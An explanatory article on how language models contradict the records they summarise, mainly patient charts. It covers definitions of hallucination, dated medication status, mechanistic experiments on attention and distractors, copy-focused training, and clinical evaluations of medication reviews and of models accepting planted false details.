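# Language model statements that contradict the source record: how they arise and how they are detected

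## What it means to contradict the record

Large language models often write from a document they are given, such as when they turn the transcript of a consultation into a clinical note, condense a hospital stay into a discharge summary, or answer a doctor's question about a patient's history. Sometimes the output conflicts with the document. It may list a drug the doctors stopped as current, or change a laboratory value of 3.5 to 5.0. Such a statement contradicts the source record, which is the document or data that the model received and ought to follow.

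Most of the evidence on these errors comes from medicine, where the record is explicit and clinicians have counted the mistakes. The practical stakes there are also rising, because clinicians at a growing number of institutions can question a patient's chart through a model inside the electronic record system, as *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) reports. Researchers usually call these errors "hallucinations", but that term also covers invented facts and gaps in a model's knowledge of the world, which makes many published error rates hard to compare.

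### One chart, four sentences

An invented patient helps distinguish the kinds of error. The patient arrives in hospital taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and leaves on apixaban, a newer drug with the same purpose. During the stay, the patient's creatinine rises. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.

| Date | Event | Where the chart holds it |
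|---|---|---|
| On admission | Warfarin among the patient's regular drugs | Admission medication list, repeated in the admission note |
| 1 March | Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL | Laboratory results |
| 3 March | Warfarin stopped | Orders |
| 4 March | Creatinine 2.3 mg/dL | Laboratory results |
| 5 March | Apixaban started | Orders |
| 7 March | Discharge | Discharge order |

Suppose a model writes the discharge summary and includes four claims that are wrong or baseless for different reasons: the patient takes warfarin, creatinine peaked at 1.1, the patient has asthma, and apixaban is a vitamin K antagonist.

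Sorting them requires the idea of entailment. A text entails a claim if anyone who accepts the text must also accept the claim. The laboratory results above entail that creatinine reached at least 2.3, but not that the kidneys recovered. Computer scientists have turned this relation into a standard test. *Lightweight transformers for clinical natural language processing* uses MedNLI, a medical dataset in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

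The record, as read on a stated date, supports a single claim if it entails the claim, and contradicts it if it entails that the claim is false. If the record does neither, the claim is unsupported. VeriFact, a system for checking hospital summaries, uses nearly the same three verdicts (supported, not supported, not addressed).

The chart on 7 March contradicts "takes warfarin" because of the order of 3 March. The admission note supports the claim, but only for an earlier date. "Creatinine peaked at 1.1" also contradicts the chart. The number 1.1 appears in the laboratory results, so a program that only searched for it would pass the sentence, because finding the error requires comparing two values.

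The statement "has asthma" is unsupported because the chart contains no evidence for or against it, and the patient may well have asthma. What an omission implies depends on the part of the chart. A discharge medication list is supposed to be complete, so a drug's absence from it is decent evidence that the patient should not be taking it. An omission from a progress note is weaker evidence because the note isn't expected to list everything.

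The claim about apixaban is a knowledge error. Warfarin is the vitamin K antagonist, while apixaban blocks a clotting protein called factor Xa. A reader could confirm the error in a pharmacology textbook but not in a patient's chart. Some definitions don't separate knowledge errors from contradictions of the record. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) counts any misleading medical content as a medical hallucination, which puts all four sentences in one class.

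An omission is a different kind of failure because checking a summary claim by claim does not reveal it. If the summary never mentioned the kidneys, the record could support every claim in it and the next doctor would still lack information about them. In a real example from Cahoon and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked about a patient's history of pancreatitis. It reported the episodes of December 2020 and May 2022 but left out two later admissions at which the patient's lipase, a pancreatic enzyme, had been normal.

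### A drug's status has a date

Suppose a patient's chart shows that warfarin was stopped on 3 March and apixaban was started on 5 March. "Takes warfarin" was true on 2 March and false on 4 March, so the sentence cannot be checked without a date. A discharge summary implies one, since its list of current drugs describes the patient on leaving hospital. Checking the list for a 7 March discharge still requires a small assumption, that a stopped drug stays stopped until the chart shows a restart. If the 3 March order had only paused warfarin, the chart would be much less clear about whether the patient was taking it on 7 March. "Switched to apixaban on 3 March" would also contradict the record, because the patient was on neither drug from 3 to 5 March.

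*Cross- & multi-lingual medication detection* describes CMED, a collection of more than 500 clinical notes in which annotators labeled each drug name by whether the note reports a change to that medication. If it does, further labels give the action (a start, an increase, a decrease), its timing, how certain it is, who initiated it, and whether the text negates it.

The action in a drug mention seems harder to label correctly than the drug's name. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compared labels for 582 drug mentions in clinic notes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center with the results of an audit. The labels matched the audit on the drug name 92% of the time but on the action only 53% of the time. It is unclear whether independent human reviewers carried out the audit, so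 the gap is only suggestive.

How much a record's age matters depends on the kind of fact it contains. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, a 2026 paper on reconciling what patients report with their records, describes a reconciliation engine that gives less weight to a medication list from two years ago but does not discount an allergy because the entry is old.

Dates are hard to handle because a hospital chart may list the same drug in the admission list, the orders and several notes, which different people update at different times. Jiang and colleagues took 27,552 drug mentions from clinic notes and looked for each in the structured medication history, which is stored as database entries. Only 16.7% had an exact match at the same visit. The share rose to 90.2% when they also accepted the same ingredient or the same broad class of drug, within 30 days before or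 after the visit. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from naming and timing. However, the looser criterion could match warfarin with apixaban as members of one class, which would hide a switch from one to the other, the kind of change that matters here.

In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 105 hospital notes with the database tables for the same patients. Of 8,042 items, 2,195 (27%) were inconsistent with the tables. The rate was 42% in discharge summaries and 16% in physicians' notes. "Inconsistent" includes items missing from the tables, so these figures are upper limits on direct conflict. They are still high enough that a model could copy one part of a chart perfectly and contradict another.

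Old statements also get copied into new documents. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million clinical notes duplicated earlier documentation. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* points out that software can also import the medication list into each new note. If a doctor had pasted the admission medication list into a note on 6 March, warfarin would appear in a document newer than the order that stopped it. Trusting the latest document would then give the wrong answer, because the date that matters is the date of the event, which copied text often hides.

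Stopped drugs are a known source of error even without a language model. *CancelRx case study*, on electronic cancellation of prescriptions, cites one study in which discontinued drugs accounted for 41% of the differences between clinic and pharmacy medication lists. In another, pharmacies still dispensed 5% of the drugs that clinicians had stopped.

The admission list and the stop order are each correct for their own date, so they do not conflict. Two entries that gave different answers for 7 March would conflict, and someone would have to decide which to accept. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) call a rule for making that decision a conflict policy, and argue that every test of hallucination assumes one, whether or not its designers write it down. For the invented chart, a reasonable policy is to accept a signed order over a copied list. Where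 no policy settles the matter, the right verdict is that the chart is in conflict, and a model that picked either entry has not clearly erred.

Test designers make this mistake too. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a set of questions about hospital records, 78 of 120 adjudicated questions had faults. Ten of them compared the wrong medication lists, such as inpatient orders with discharge drugs. In another 16, the official answer was the opposite of what was in the chart, so a model that read the chart correctly would have lost marks.

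### "Intrinsic" and "extrinsic"

Most papers on this subject use the older terms "intrinsic hallucination" and "extrinsic hallucination", though the meanings of both have shifted. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distinction in a study of one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles. It defined an intrinsic hallucination as one that misrepresents material in the article, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that adds material from outside it.

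A hallucination is classed as intrinsic because of where its words came from, so it may not contradict the source. One system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" when summarizing an article that named him only as a likely candidate. Maynez and colleagues count this as intrinsic because the terms occur in the article, though they note that the article does not confirm the claim. By the definitions above, the claim would be unsupported. The study's annotators found intrinsic hallucinations in 17% to 20% of the summaries from four systems and in 7% of the journalists' own summaries, but these figures can include unsupported claims as well as contradictions.

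*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) narrows "intrinsic hallucination" to output that contradicts the source. For example, an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, but the summary gives 2021. "Extrinsic hallucination" is output that the source neither supports nor contradicts, and it may still be true. These terms correspond closely to "contradiction" and "unsupported claim".

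Models then began to answer questions without a source document, so "cannot be verified from the source" no longer worked as a definition of extrinsic hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) redefined it as output inconsistent with the model's training data. The paper also widened "intrinsic" to include content that the input doesn't support. In the invented summary, "has asthma" is extrinsic under the 2022 definitions but arguably both intrinsic and extrinsic under the 2025 ones.

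Both senses of "extrinsic" are still in use. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, uses the older one, and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses the newer. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, combines them as inconsistency with "training data or reality". Comparing scores across benchmarks therefore partly means comparing definitions, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) puts it. The problem does not seem to be fading. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) report in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that the term still has no consensus definition and that the share of papers defining it explicitly has fallen since 2021.

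Whichever terms are used, a claim can be true and still contradict the record. Bang and colleagues imagine a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, and a model that answers "Paris" when asked where, according to the document, the games took place. The games were in Paris, but the answer contradicts the document. This matters in a hospital because a typical value or a usual dose may be plausible for most patients but false for the patient in the chart.

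Some clinical annotation schemes avoid the old terms. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) uses the label "Contradicted Fact" alongside labels for unsupported conditions, procedures and medications. The boundary between contradicted and unsupported content is still not sharp, since annotators who are unsure between two labels must choose whichever comes first in the list.

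### How the record reaches the model

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called its context window, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Long patient charts often exceed it. Cahoon and colleagues built their benchmark from 68 Stanford patients with a median of 400 earlier notes each, and one patient had 9,319. They chose patients with at least 100 notes, so these charts are longer than average, but summaries are most useful for patients like these.

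Two methods are commonly used to work around the context limit. The simpler one fills the window with the most recent notes and drops the rest. The other, retrieval, uses a search program to pick out passages that seem relevant to the question, by shared words or similar meaning, and gives only those to the model. Either method can leave out the line that answers the question. Of the benchmark's 508 questions, 63 depended on evidence more than 180,000 tokens back. Retrieval can reach that far, but a search for "current medications" might well return the admission list and miss a brief order to stop one of the drugs.

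A model can also contradict the record when the right passage is in its context window. Cahoon and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the recent notes of a patient with a bone marrow disease and asked about the latest biopsy. The model made contradictory claims about whether the biopsy existed, although the report was in the window, among duplicated text and unclear dates. With retrieval, the model found the report.

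Liu and colleagues distinguish the text a model is given from the reference used to judge its output. If retrieval delivered the admission list without the stop order, "takes warfarin" would agree with everything the model was given but still contradict the chart. The remedy would be better search, whereas a model that was given both entries and chose the wrong one misread the record.

The model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the input and the text so far. The software selects one, appends it and repeats the process. After the words "discharged on", both "warfarin" and "apixaban" may be likely continuations, since both names occur in the input. This process does not compare the finished sentence with the chart. A developer can add a separate checker or instruct the model to reread its draft, but these extra steps can also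 fail.

### Scoring a checker

Precision and recall measure how well a checker works. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags. Suppose a set of summaries contains 100 claims, 10 of them wrong, and the checker flags 8 claims, of which 6 are wrong. Its precision is 6 out of 8, or 75%, and its recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%.

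Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. The checker in the example wrongly flagged 2 of the 90 correct claims. At the same rates, on 1,000 claims of which only 10 are wrong, it would still catch 6 errors but raise about 22 false alarms, so its precision would drop to roughly 21%. A test set with many errors, injected so that the right answers are known, can therefore make a tool look much better than it would on a ward.

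Automated entailment tests have been one way to build such a checker since the start. Maynez and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of sentences and applied it to whole articles and their summaries. Its scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.20 or less for word overlap. It also labelled 20% of the journalists' summaries as contradicting their articles, which suggests many false alarms.

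"Precision" and "recall" sometimes describe the answers rather than the checker. Cahoon and colleagues define fact recall as the share of facts in a reference answer that the model's response includes, so a low score indicates omission. Fact precision is the share of the response's facts that the reference answer also contains. Across nine models, recall ranged from 0.28 to 0.78 and precision from 0.17 to 0.63. Most of the extra facts were accurate but unrequested. In a sample of 50 questions, 99.2% of the facts in the responses were faithful to the chart. Even so, if the remaining errors were independent and each response contained 20 facts, about one response in seven would contain at least one error.

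## Experiments on why models depart from a document in front of them

In the simplest case, a model contradicts a chart because retrieval or the context limit kept it from seeing the deciding entry. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) created a controlled version of this case in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. Their prompts contain a line such as "KEY1 = [apple]", then filler text, then a question about the value of KEY1. They removed the evidence by replacing the value with the word "REDACTED" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. A model's accuracy on the redacted prompts shows how often it can answer correctly by guessing and following other cues.

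That baseline determines how much information the missing line has to supply. If the chance of a right answer is p₀ without the line and p with it, the line must supply at least p log₂(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) bits. Raising a 5% chance to 90% takes about 3.4 bits (the paper gives 3.2). In the invented chart, for example, notes copied from the admission list would make "warfarin" a likely output, and if the orders of 3 and 5 March were missing, nothing in the input could correct it.

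The same test works on ordinary documents. Karim and colleagues took reading-comprehension answers from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and measured a verifier's confidence in them with and without the passages cited as evidence. When the passages changed that confidence enough, 83% of answers were right, compared with 62% of the rest. Only 21% of answers passed this check, so most would still need another form of review.

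### Learned associations

Errors are harder to explain when the input contained the correct information. One possible cause is what the model learned in training. According to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that language models often repeated memorized facts even when the supplied text contradicted them. A typical test puts a false sentence, such as "The capital of France is London", before a question about the capital of France.

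*PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 9,448 questions in 65 tasks, grouped by the likely source of a model's failure: wrong or outdated stored facts, missing facts, faulty reasoning, or ignored instructions. On the questions about wrong or outdated facts, 24 models had error rates from 13.8% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 26.2% (GLM-4). This group also includes questions that normally come without a document, such as tests of common misconceptions, so these rates don't measure how often models contradict a document.

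Wu and colleagues also mapped attention in some models. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, most of which contain several attention heads. These small components each pass information from earlier tokens to the token being processed. A head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes to the head's output.

When the input contradicted a stored fact, the maps showed attention spread across names in general, with little on the words that determined the correct answer. Wu and colleagues infer that the model then gave its memorized answer. When a model lacked the relevant knowledge, its attention concentrated on misleading words in the text, and it gave a confident wrong answer based on them.

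The attention maps alone are weak evidence that scattered attention causes wrong answers. They come from a small set of examples built for the purpose and show only that the two occurred together. Such patterns might still help to detect errors, as might sampling several answers to the same question, but establishing a cause requires changing the attention and seeing whether the answer changes.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) replicated earlier studies in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, using GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion. A typical prompt was "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". For each model, they chose 10,000 prompts that it completed correctly without the false sentence.

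With the false sentence present, GPT-2 gave the true answer to only 412 of the 10,000. It usually copied the false answer, following the prompt over what it had memorized, which is the reverse of the 2021 finding. The true answer appeared more often, up to 2,186 times, when the false statement had a different sentence structure from the question. An order in a chart rarely has the same structure as a sentence in a discharge summary, so copying from chart to summary may be less reliable than copying in these prompts.

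Campregher and colleagues then strengthened two of GPT-2's heads tenfold at the position of the false word, and the number of true answers rose to 5,274. Strengthening random heads in the same layers mostly left the false answer in place, so these two heads influence the outcome. When the prompt contained a true statement, the same intervention lowered the share of correct answers to below 70%, so the heads don't favor the truth but seem to suppress copying in general.

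The heads don't seem to retrieve much knowledge either. When they were strengthened, GPT-2 answered correctly 71% of the time if the answer was part of the subject's name, but 23% if it wasn't. In Pythia-6.9B, one head favored copying when the answer was a place and recall when it was a language, so findings about countries and languages may not hold for drugs.

Suppose a model's training data paired admissions like the invented patient's with warfarin far more often than with apixaban. That association could raise the probability of "warfarin" after "discharged on", even with the apixaban order in the input. Heads that suppress copying would make this error more likely, because the model has to copy the right answer for this patient from the input.

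### The right value, read out wrongly

An error can also arise after the model has processed the right value. Karim and colleagues studied prompts in which an explicit rule determines one correct answer, and they call any other output a "procedural hallucination". In one task, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and KEY2 to "banana", with filler after each, and asks for KEY1. In another, the prompt gives the same key three values in turn and asks for the first. In the main experiments, the filler also repeats a competing value 12 times. With about 50 candidate words, random guessing would be correct about 2% of the time.

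The researchers sorted errors by the scores, called logits, that a model gives to possible next tokens. They call an error a gating error if the top-scoring token is not a candidate (a punctuation mark, for example) and a binding error if it is the wrong candidate.

Accuracy on the two-key questions varied widely between models. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered 10.7% correctly and Gemma-2-2B answered 99.5%. Llama-3.2-3B scored 38.5% at 2,048 tokens. Binding errors made up 60% to 100% of all errors in these tests, but that result depends on the filler. When the filler repeated a single token instead of the competing value, gating errors made up 79% of Qwen's errors at 256 tokens and all of them at 1,024 tokens.

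To test whether the model still held the right value internally, Karim and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). For Qwen's binding errors at a distance of 256 tokens, a probe on the final layer recovered the right value 74% of the time. This fell to 39% at 512 tokens. In the first-value task, the figures were 35% and 12%.

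They express the gap between what a model encodes and what it outputs as a ratio:

routing efficiency = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

Here V is the correct value, Y is the model's choice among the candidates, and H is the model's internal state. I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A ratio near 1 means the output uses nearly everything the model has encoded about the answer. At 256 tokens, Qwen's choices carried at least 0.45 nats about the correct value (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the probe's accuracy corresponds to roughly 2.3 nats. The comparison is rough because the probe's figure comes only from trials the model got wrong.

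A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model could have used it. To get causal evidence, the researchers used activation patching. They ran a model on an easy prompt and a hard one that differed only in the filler, then copied one component's activations from the easy run into the hard run. Patching the most effective single attention layer restored 18% to 36% of the lost margin between the right answer and its competitor, depending on the model. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off one attention head improved the margin and switching off another worsened it. Late attention layers therefore contribute to these errors, but no single layer accounts for most of the loss.

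Restating the correct value every 128 tokens had a much larger effect. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. But whoever inserts the reminder must already know the answer. The researchers designed controls with irrelevant or wrong reminders but reported no results for them, so some of the gain could come from the repeated format. Reminders failed for Llama-3.2-3B in the first-value task at 2,048 tokens, where the model had mostly stopped producing candidate words.

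Results were less clear in a more natural task based on notes. At the longest distance, reminders raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 43% to 60% and Gemma-2-9B's from 82% to 100%. Without reminders, Gemma's accuracy rose with distance, from 33% to 82%, as the model abstained less often. A simple account of fading evidence does not easily explain that rise, and Karim and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanisms explain errors on real documents.

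In the invented chart, the stop order would be the correct value, and the copied medication lists that repeat "warfarin" would be the filler. A model might encode the stop order and still output "warfarin". A line just before the summary, such as "warfarin stopped 3 March, apixaban started 5 March", might help, but a clinician or a program would first have to work out the drug's status.

### Irrelevant text

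Most of a long chart is irrelevant to any one question. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) investigates why irrelevant text lowers accuracy even when it offers no competing answer. In the paper's running example, a model completes "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently" before the prompt lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 2.3, compared with 2.6 for a false statement that the capital is Munich.

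The irrelevant sentence draws some attention heads away from the question. These heads then contribute more to words related to computers and, more damagingly, less to "Berlin". The model's internal representation of Germany stays largely intact but, as in the work on procedural hallucinations, has too little effect on the output.

Kukreja and colleagues scored each attention head by multiplying its attention to the irrelevant text by the drop in its support for the right answer. They selected about ten high-scoring heads per model, roughly 1% of all heads, leaving out those that also retrieve useful evidence. They then masked the selected heads so that, at the position where the model predicts the next token, these heads could not attend to the surrounding context.

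They chose the heads once, using simple factual questions, and applied the same mask to four other tasks in four open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the mask recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, calculated as (E − D) / (C − D), where C is accuracy on clean input, D is accuracy with distractors, and E is accuracy with distractors and the mask. Masking changes the model while the input stays the same, so its effect is much better evidence of a cause than an attention map is.

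Individual results varied widely. Two of the tasks involve answering questions from documents: HotpotQA uses Wikipedia paragraphs and PubMedQA uses abstracts of medical papers.

| Model and task | Irrelevant texts added | Clean | With distractors | With mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 8 | 72% | 24% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 8 | 68% | 18% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B, PubMedQA | 4 | 86% | 58% | 79% |
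| Mistral-7B, PubMedQA | 2 | 86% | 58% | 58% |
| Pythia-6.9B, PubMedQA | 1 | 62% | 66% | 57% |

In the last row, the extra abstract happened to help and the mask made results worse. The headline recovery for PubMedQA is 63%, but it drops to 45% when averaged only over the conditions where the researchers tried all their interventions.

The mask also has side effects when useful and irrelevant text appear together, as they do in any chart. In a test that placed an irrelevant passage before a helpful one, masking both passages made the right answer less probable in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The alternative, masking only the irrelevant passage, requires knowing in advance which passage is irrelevant.

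In the invented chart, for example, wound-care notes and diet orders could lower the score for "apixaban" until it fell below the score for "warfarin". The old warfarin entry would not count as irrelevant text in this sense, because it supplies a competing answer.

### Larger models

Most of these experiments require access to a model's internals, which restricts them to open models, and nearly all of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Kukreja and colleagues also tested larger models. Adding one irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems lowered Llama-3.1-70B's score from 57.8% to 40.8% and Qwen2.5-72B's from 90.0% to 84.0%. When the researchers replaced the internal state at the last position with the state from a clean run, both models scored higher than they had on clean input. This suggests that the damage can be reversed in large models too, but doing so requires a clean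 version of the prompt. They did not test the ten-head mask at this size.

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the warfarin problem in commercial models. Of its 5,781 examples, 960 contain statements that conflict because they hold at different times, and nearly all of these take at least two steps of reasoning to resolve. With all the evidence provided, GPT-5 answered 68.0% of the 960 correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 61.9%.

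Yang and colleagues also found a bias toward whichever evidence came first. In Llama-3.1-8B's summaries about people or things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69% of the evidence's measured influence. Karim and colleagues often saw the opposite, a recency bias, so the direction probably depends on the model and the task. A bias toward early text would favor warfarin in a chart that runs from oldest to newest, and apixaban in one that starts with the newest entry.

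The activations of Llama-3.1-8B and of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, contained a signal that distinguished conflicting from consistent input, but the models did not reliably resolve the conflict. Outside researchers cannot check for such a signal in GPT-5 or Claude because they do not have access to those models' activations.

Making a model larger doesn't seem to guarantee that it will follow the document. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists scores on FaithEval, a test whose documents contradict common knowledge and whose correct answers follow the document. Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.5%, Llama-3.1-70B 55.2%, and GPT-4o 47.5%. Long and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on memory, though the pattern has exceptions.

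All of these commercial models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Claude Opus 4.7's contradictory claims about a biopsy report in its context window, described earlier, indicate that the problem persists in newer models, but a single case can't show which mechanism was responsible.

### Training a model to copy

Long and colleagues propose training a model to answer largely in the source's own words. They had noticed that, among six models answering 839 questions from supplied text, the ones that copied more of it tended to hallucinate less.

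The researchers generated six responses to each training question, three of them using prompts that called for heavy copying. Automatic checks removed responses that were unfaithful, irrelevant or clumsy, and a judge model ranked the rest. If a question had a reference answer, the researchers added it to the best copying response and added wrong answers to the other copying responses. They then used direct preference optimization, a training method that makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

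Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.6% on FaithEval after training on only 365 questions, compared with 68.1% for the best rival method. Llama-3-8B scored 92.8%, compared with 80.2% for a rival trained on 18,000 examples. However, 241 of the 365 questions came from FaithEval. The test used the remaining 759 FaithEval questions, so the models had already trained on questions of the same type.

Results on ConFiQA, which contributed no training questions, are more persuasive. Its hardest part replaces every fact in a chain of reasoning with a false one, and the model should follow the altered text. The trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.5%, while the original model scored 15.5% when prompted to rely on the text. On PubMedQA questions with unaltered text, the gains were small. Mistral-7B improved from 88.6% to 91.4%, and Llama-3-8B from 97.3% to 97.5%.

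Copying only partly explains these gains. When Long and colleagues left out adding right and wrong answers, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. Their analysis of activations suggests that training mainly reduced the influence of memorized knowledge and hardly changed the representation of the supplied text. Like the attention maps, this analysis is correlational.

Some forms of copying produce awkward prose. When Mistral-7B was prompted to select source sentences and put them in order, its text had an average perplexity of 47, compared with 27 for an ordinary prompt. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and higher values suggest less fluent writing. A version that repeatedly revised its draft avoided this problem, with a perplexity of 21.

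A more serious limitation is that the training did little for questions whose answer is not in any single passage. PubMedQA records whether its expert annotators agreed at once or had to negotiate. On the questions where they agreed, the training raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 76.8% to 84.6%. On those they had to negotiate, usually because the evidence was ambiguous or implicit, its accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, though Llama-3-8B's rose slightly, from 48.9% to 51.3%. Other training experiments have had clinicians judge summaries of patients, but none of these tests did.

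Much of a discharge summary requires combining facts. No line of the invented chart contains the sentence "Creatinine peaked at 2.3", which comes from comparing several results. "Switched from warfarin to apixaban" combines two orders from different days. Wu and colleagues compared versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that training that improves one ability can damage another. The version trained on mathematical reasoning made fewer errors in mathematics, but its error rate on questions about wrong or outdated facts was 67%, compared with 43% for the base model.

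Copying also transfers whatever is wrong or out of date in the source, such as "warfarin" from the admission list. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can resist incorrect documents, using 920 health questions, each paired with two documents that contradict each other. The study found that models fine-tuned on biomedical text did well partly because they used correct documents while resisting incorrect ones. Training a model to trust whatever document it receives could weaken that resistance.

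## Errors about medicine and errors about the patient

Normand, Borsi and colleagues found that a single system can both make knowledge errors and contradict the record. Their paper, *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), describes 45 individual failures in enough detail to tell the two kinds of error apart.

### Medication reviews in the NHS

The researchers selected 300 patients from the records of more than 2.1 million adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England, and kept 277 after dropping those with faulty data. They drew a third of the 300 from patients who matched a rule for unsafe prescribing, such as a beta-blocker for someone with asthma, so the sample contains a larger share of difficult cases than an ordinary practice would.

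The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It read each record as a list of dated entries, named any medication problems and proposed an action. It could not look anything up, so everything it stated about drugs and guidelines came from its training.

An experienced clinician then read the same record next to the model's output and marked each problem and action. The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem, and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 71. Its output was completely right for only 130 of the 277 patients (47%). That figure may be too high, because the clinician saw the model's answer before forming a view. The researchers estimated from the model's consistency across repeated runs that it would be about 88% accurate in deciding whom to flag, yet the clinician agreed with it 96% of the time.

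Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures, from 148 patients, by their apparent cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when the record left matters uncertain | 51 | Stopping verapamil at once without asking why the patient took it |
| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs in a frail 80-year-old |
| Misunderstanding how UK healthcare works | 30 | Treating two tablet strengths of ramipril as a duplicate |
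| Factual error about medicine | 25 | Giving the wrong ingredients for a brand |
| Right goal, unsafe route | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

Factual errors made up 14% of the total. Five of these 25 errors were inventions about what a product contains. Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a drug for angina. In one patient's review, the model listed clopidogrel, which prevents blood clots, as an ingredient of Monomil XL and warned about a double dose. In two other reviews, it described the brand as a calcium channel blocker and as an opioid.

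For 11 patients, the model applied a threshold that contradicted UK guidelines. It reported that a 49-year-old man's 30 mg dose of citalopram, an antidepressant, exceeded a 20 mg limit for people over 45. An age-based limit is a plausible kind of rule, but the maximum at his age was 40 mg.

The 14% figure probably understates errors about medicine, because some of them appear under other causes. A pharmacist with a reference book could have caught two of these. The model recommended replacing two perindopril tablets with a single 6 mg tablet, which does not exist, and this error appears under misunderstanding UK healthcare. The model also recommended a lower dose of apixaban because of creatinine alone, although the guidelines require a further criterion, such as age over 80. This error appears under guidelines applied too rigidly.

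### Misread records

The study has no separate category for contradictions of the record. At least three of the described cases qualify, all filed under misunderstanding UK healthcare:

- A pregnant woman of 30 had two prescriptions for venlafaxine, an antidepressant: 225 mg once a day and 150 mg twice a day. The model added them up to 525 mg a day and recommended stopping both. In fact the 225 mg prescription had replaced the other, and the record noted that she was not taking them together.
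- An 84-year-old woman had a prescription for an antibiotic, with a note telling her to stop simvastatin during the course. The model reported simvastatin as still active and recommended stopping it.
- A 95-year-old man had two blood pressure drugs of the same class, ramipril and quinapril, on his active list. A note explained that ramipril was a stopgap until quinapril came back into stock. The model warned that he was taking both.

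These are errors of medication status, like "takes warfarin" in the invented chart. A list showed the drug as active, but a short annotation elsewhere showed that it wasn't. The model received the same information that the clinician's screen displayed, so missing input doesn't explain the errors. The prompt also told the model that duplicate prescriptions are often deliberate and to check whether each issue was current, so a lack of instructions doesn't explain them either.

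Three examples are too few to estimate a rate. The study counts 11 failures in which the model misinterpreted prescription records or care pathways, but not all of these contradict the record. In one, the model correctly read that a 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her medication list, and it urged her doctors to start it. The clinician pointed out that she must already be receiving insulin, probably through a pump supplied by a hospital, whose prescriptions do not appear in the primary care record.

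### False details planted in clinical text

Researchers led from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, tested how models respond to false details in the text they are given. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the experiment, from August 2025. Each fictional patient's case contained one made-up disease, symptom or test, and the researchers counted how often a model accepted and elaborated on it.

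Six models were tested on 300 cases containing invented details. According to Medical Economics (2025), GPT-4o did best, accepting the invented details in 53% of cases, while a distilled version of DeepSeek accepted them in more than 80%. A one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate reduced GPT-4o's rate to 23% and the average across all six models from 66% to 44%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most probable next token each time, did not significantly improve the results. Random variation in word choice therefore seems unlikely to explain these errors well.

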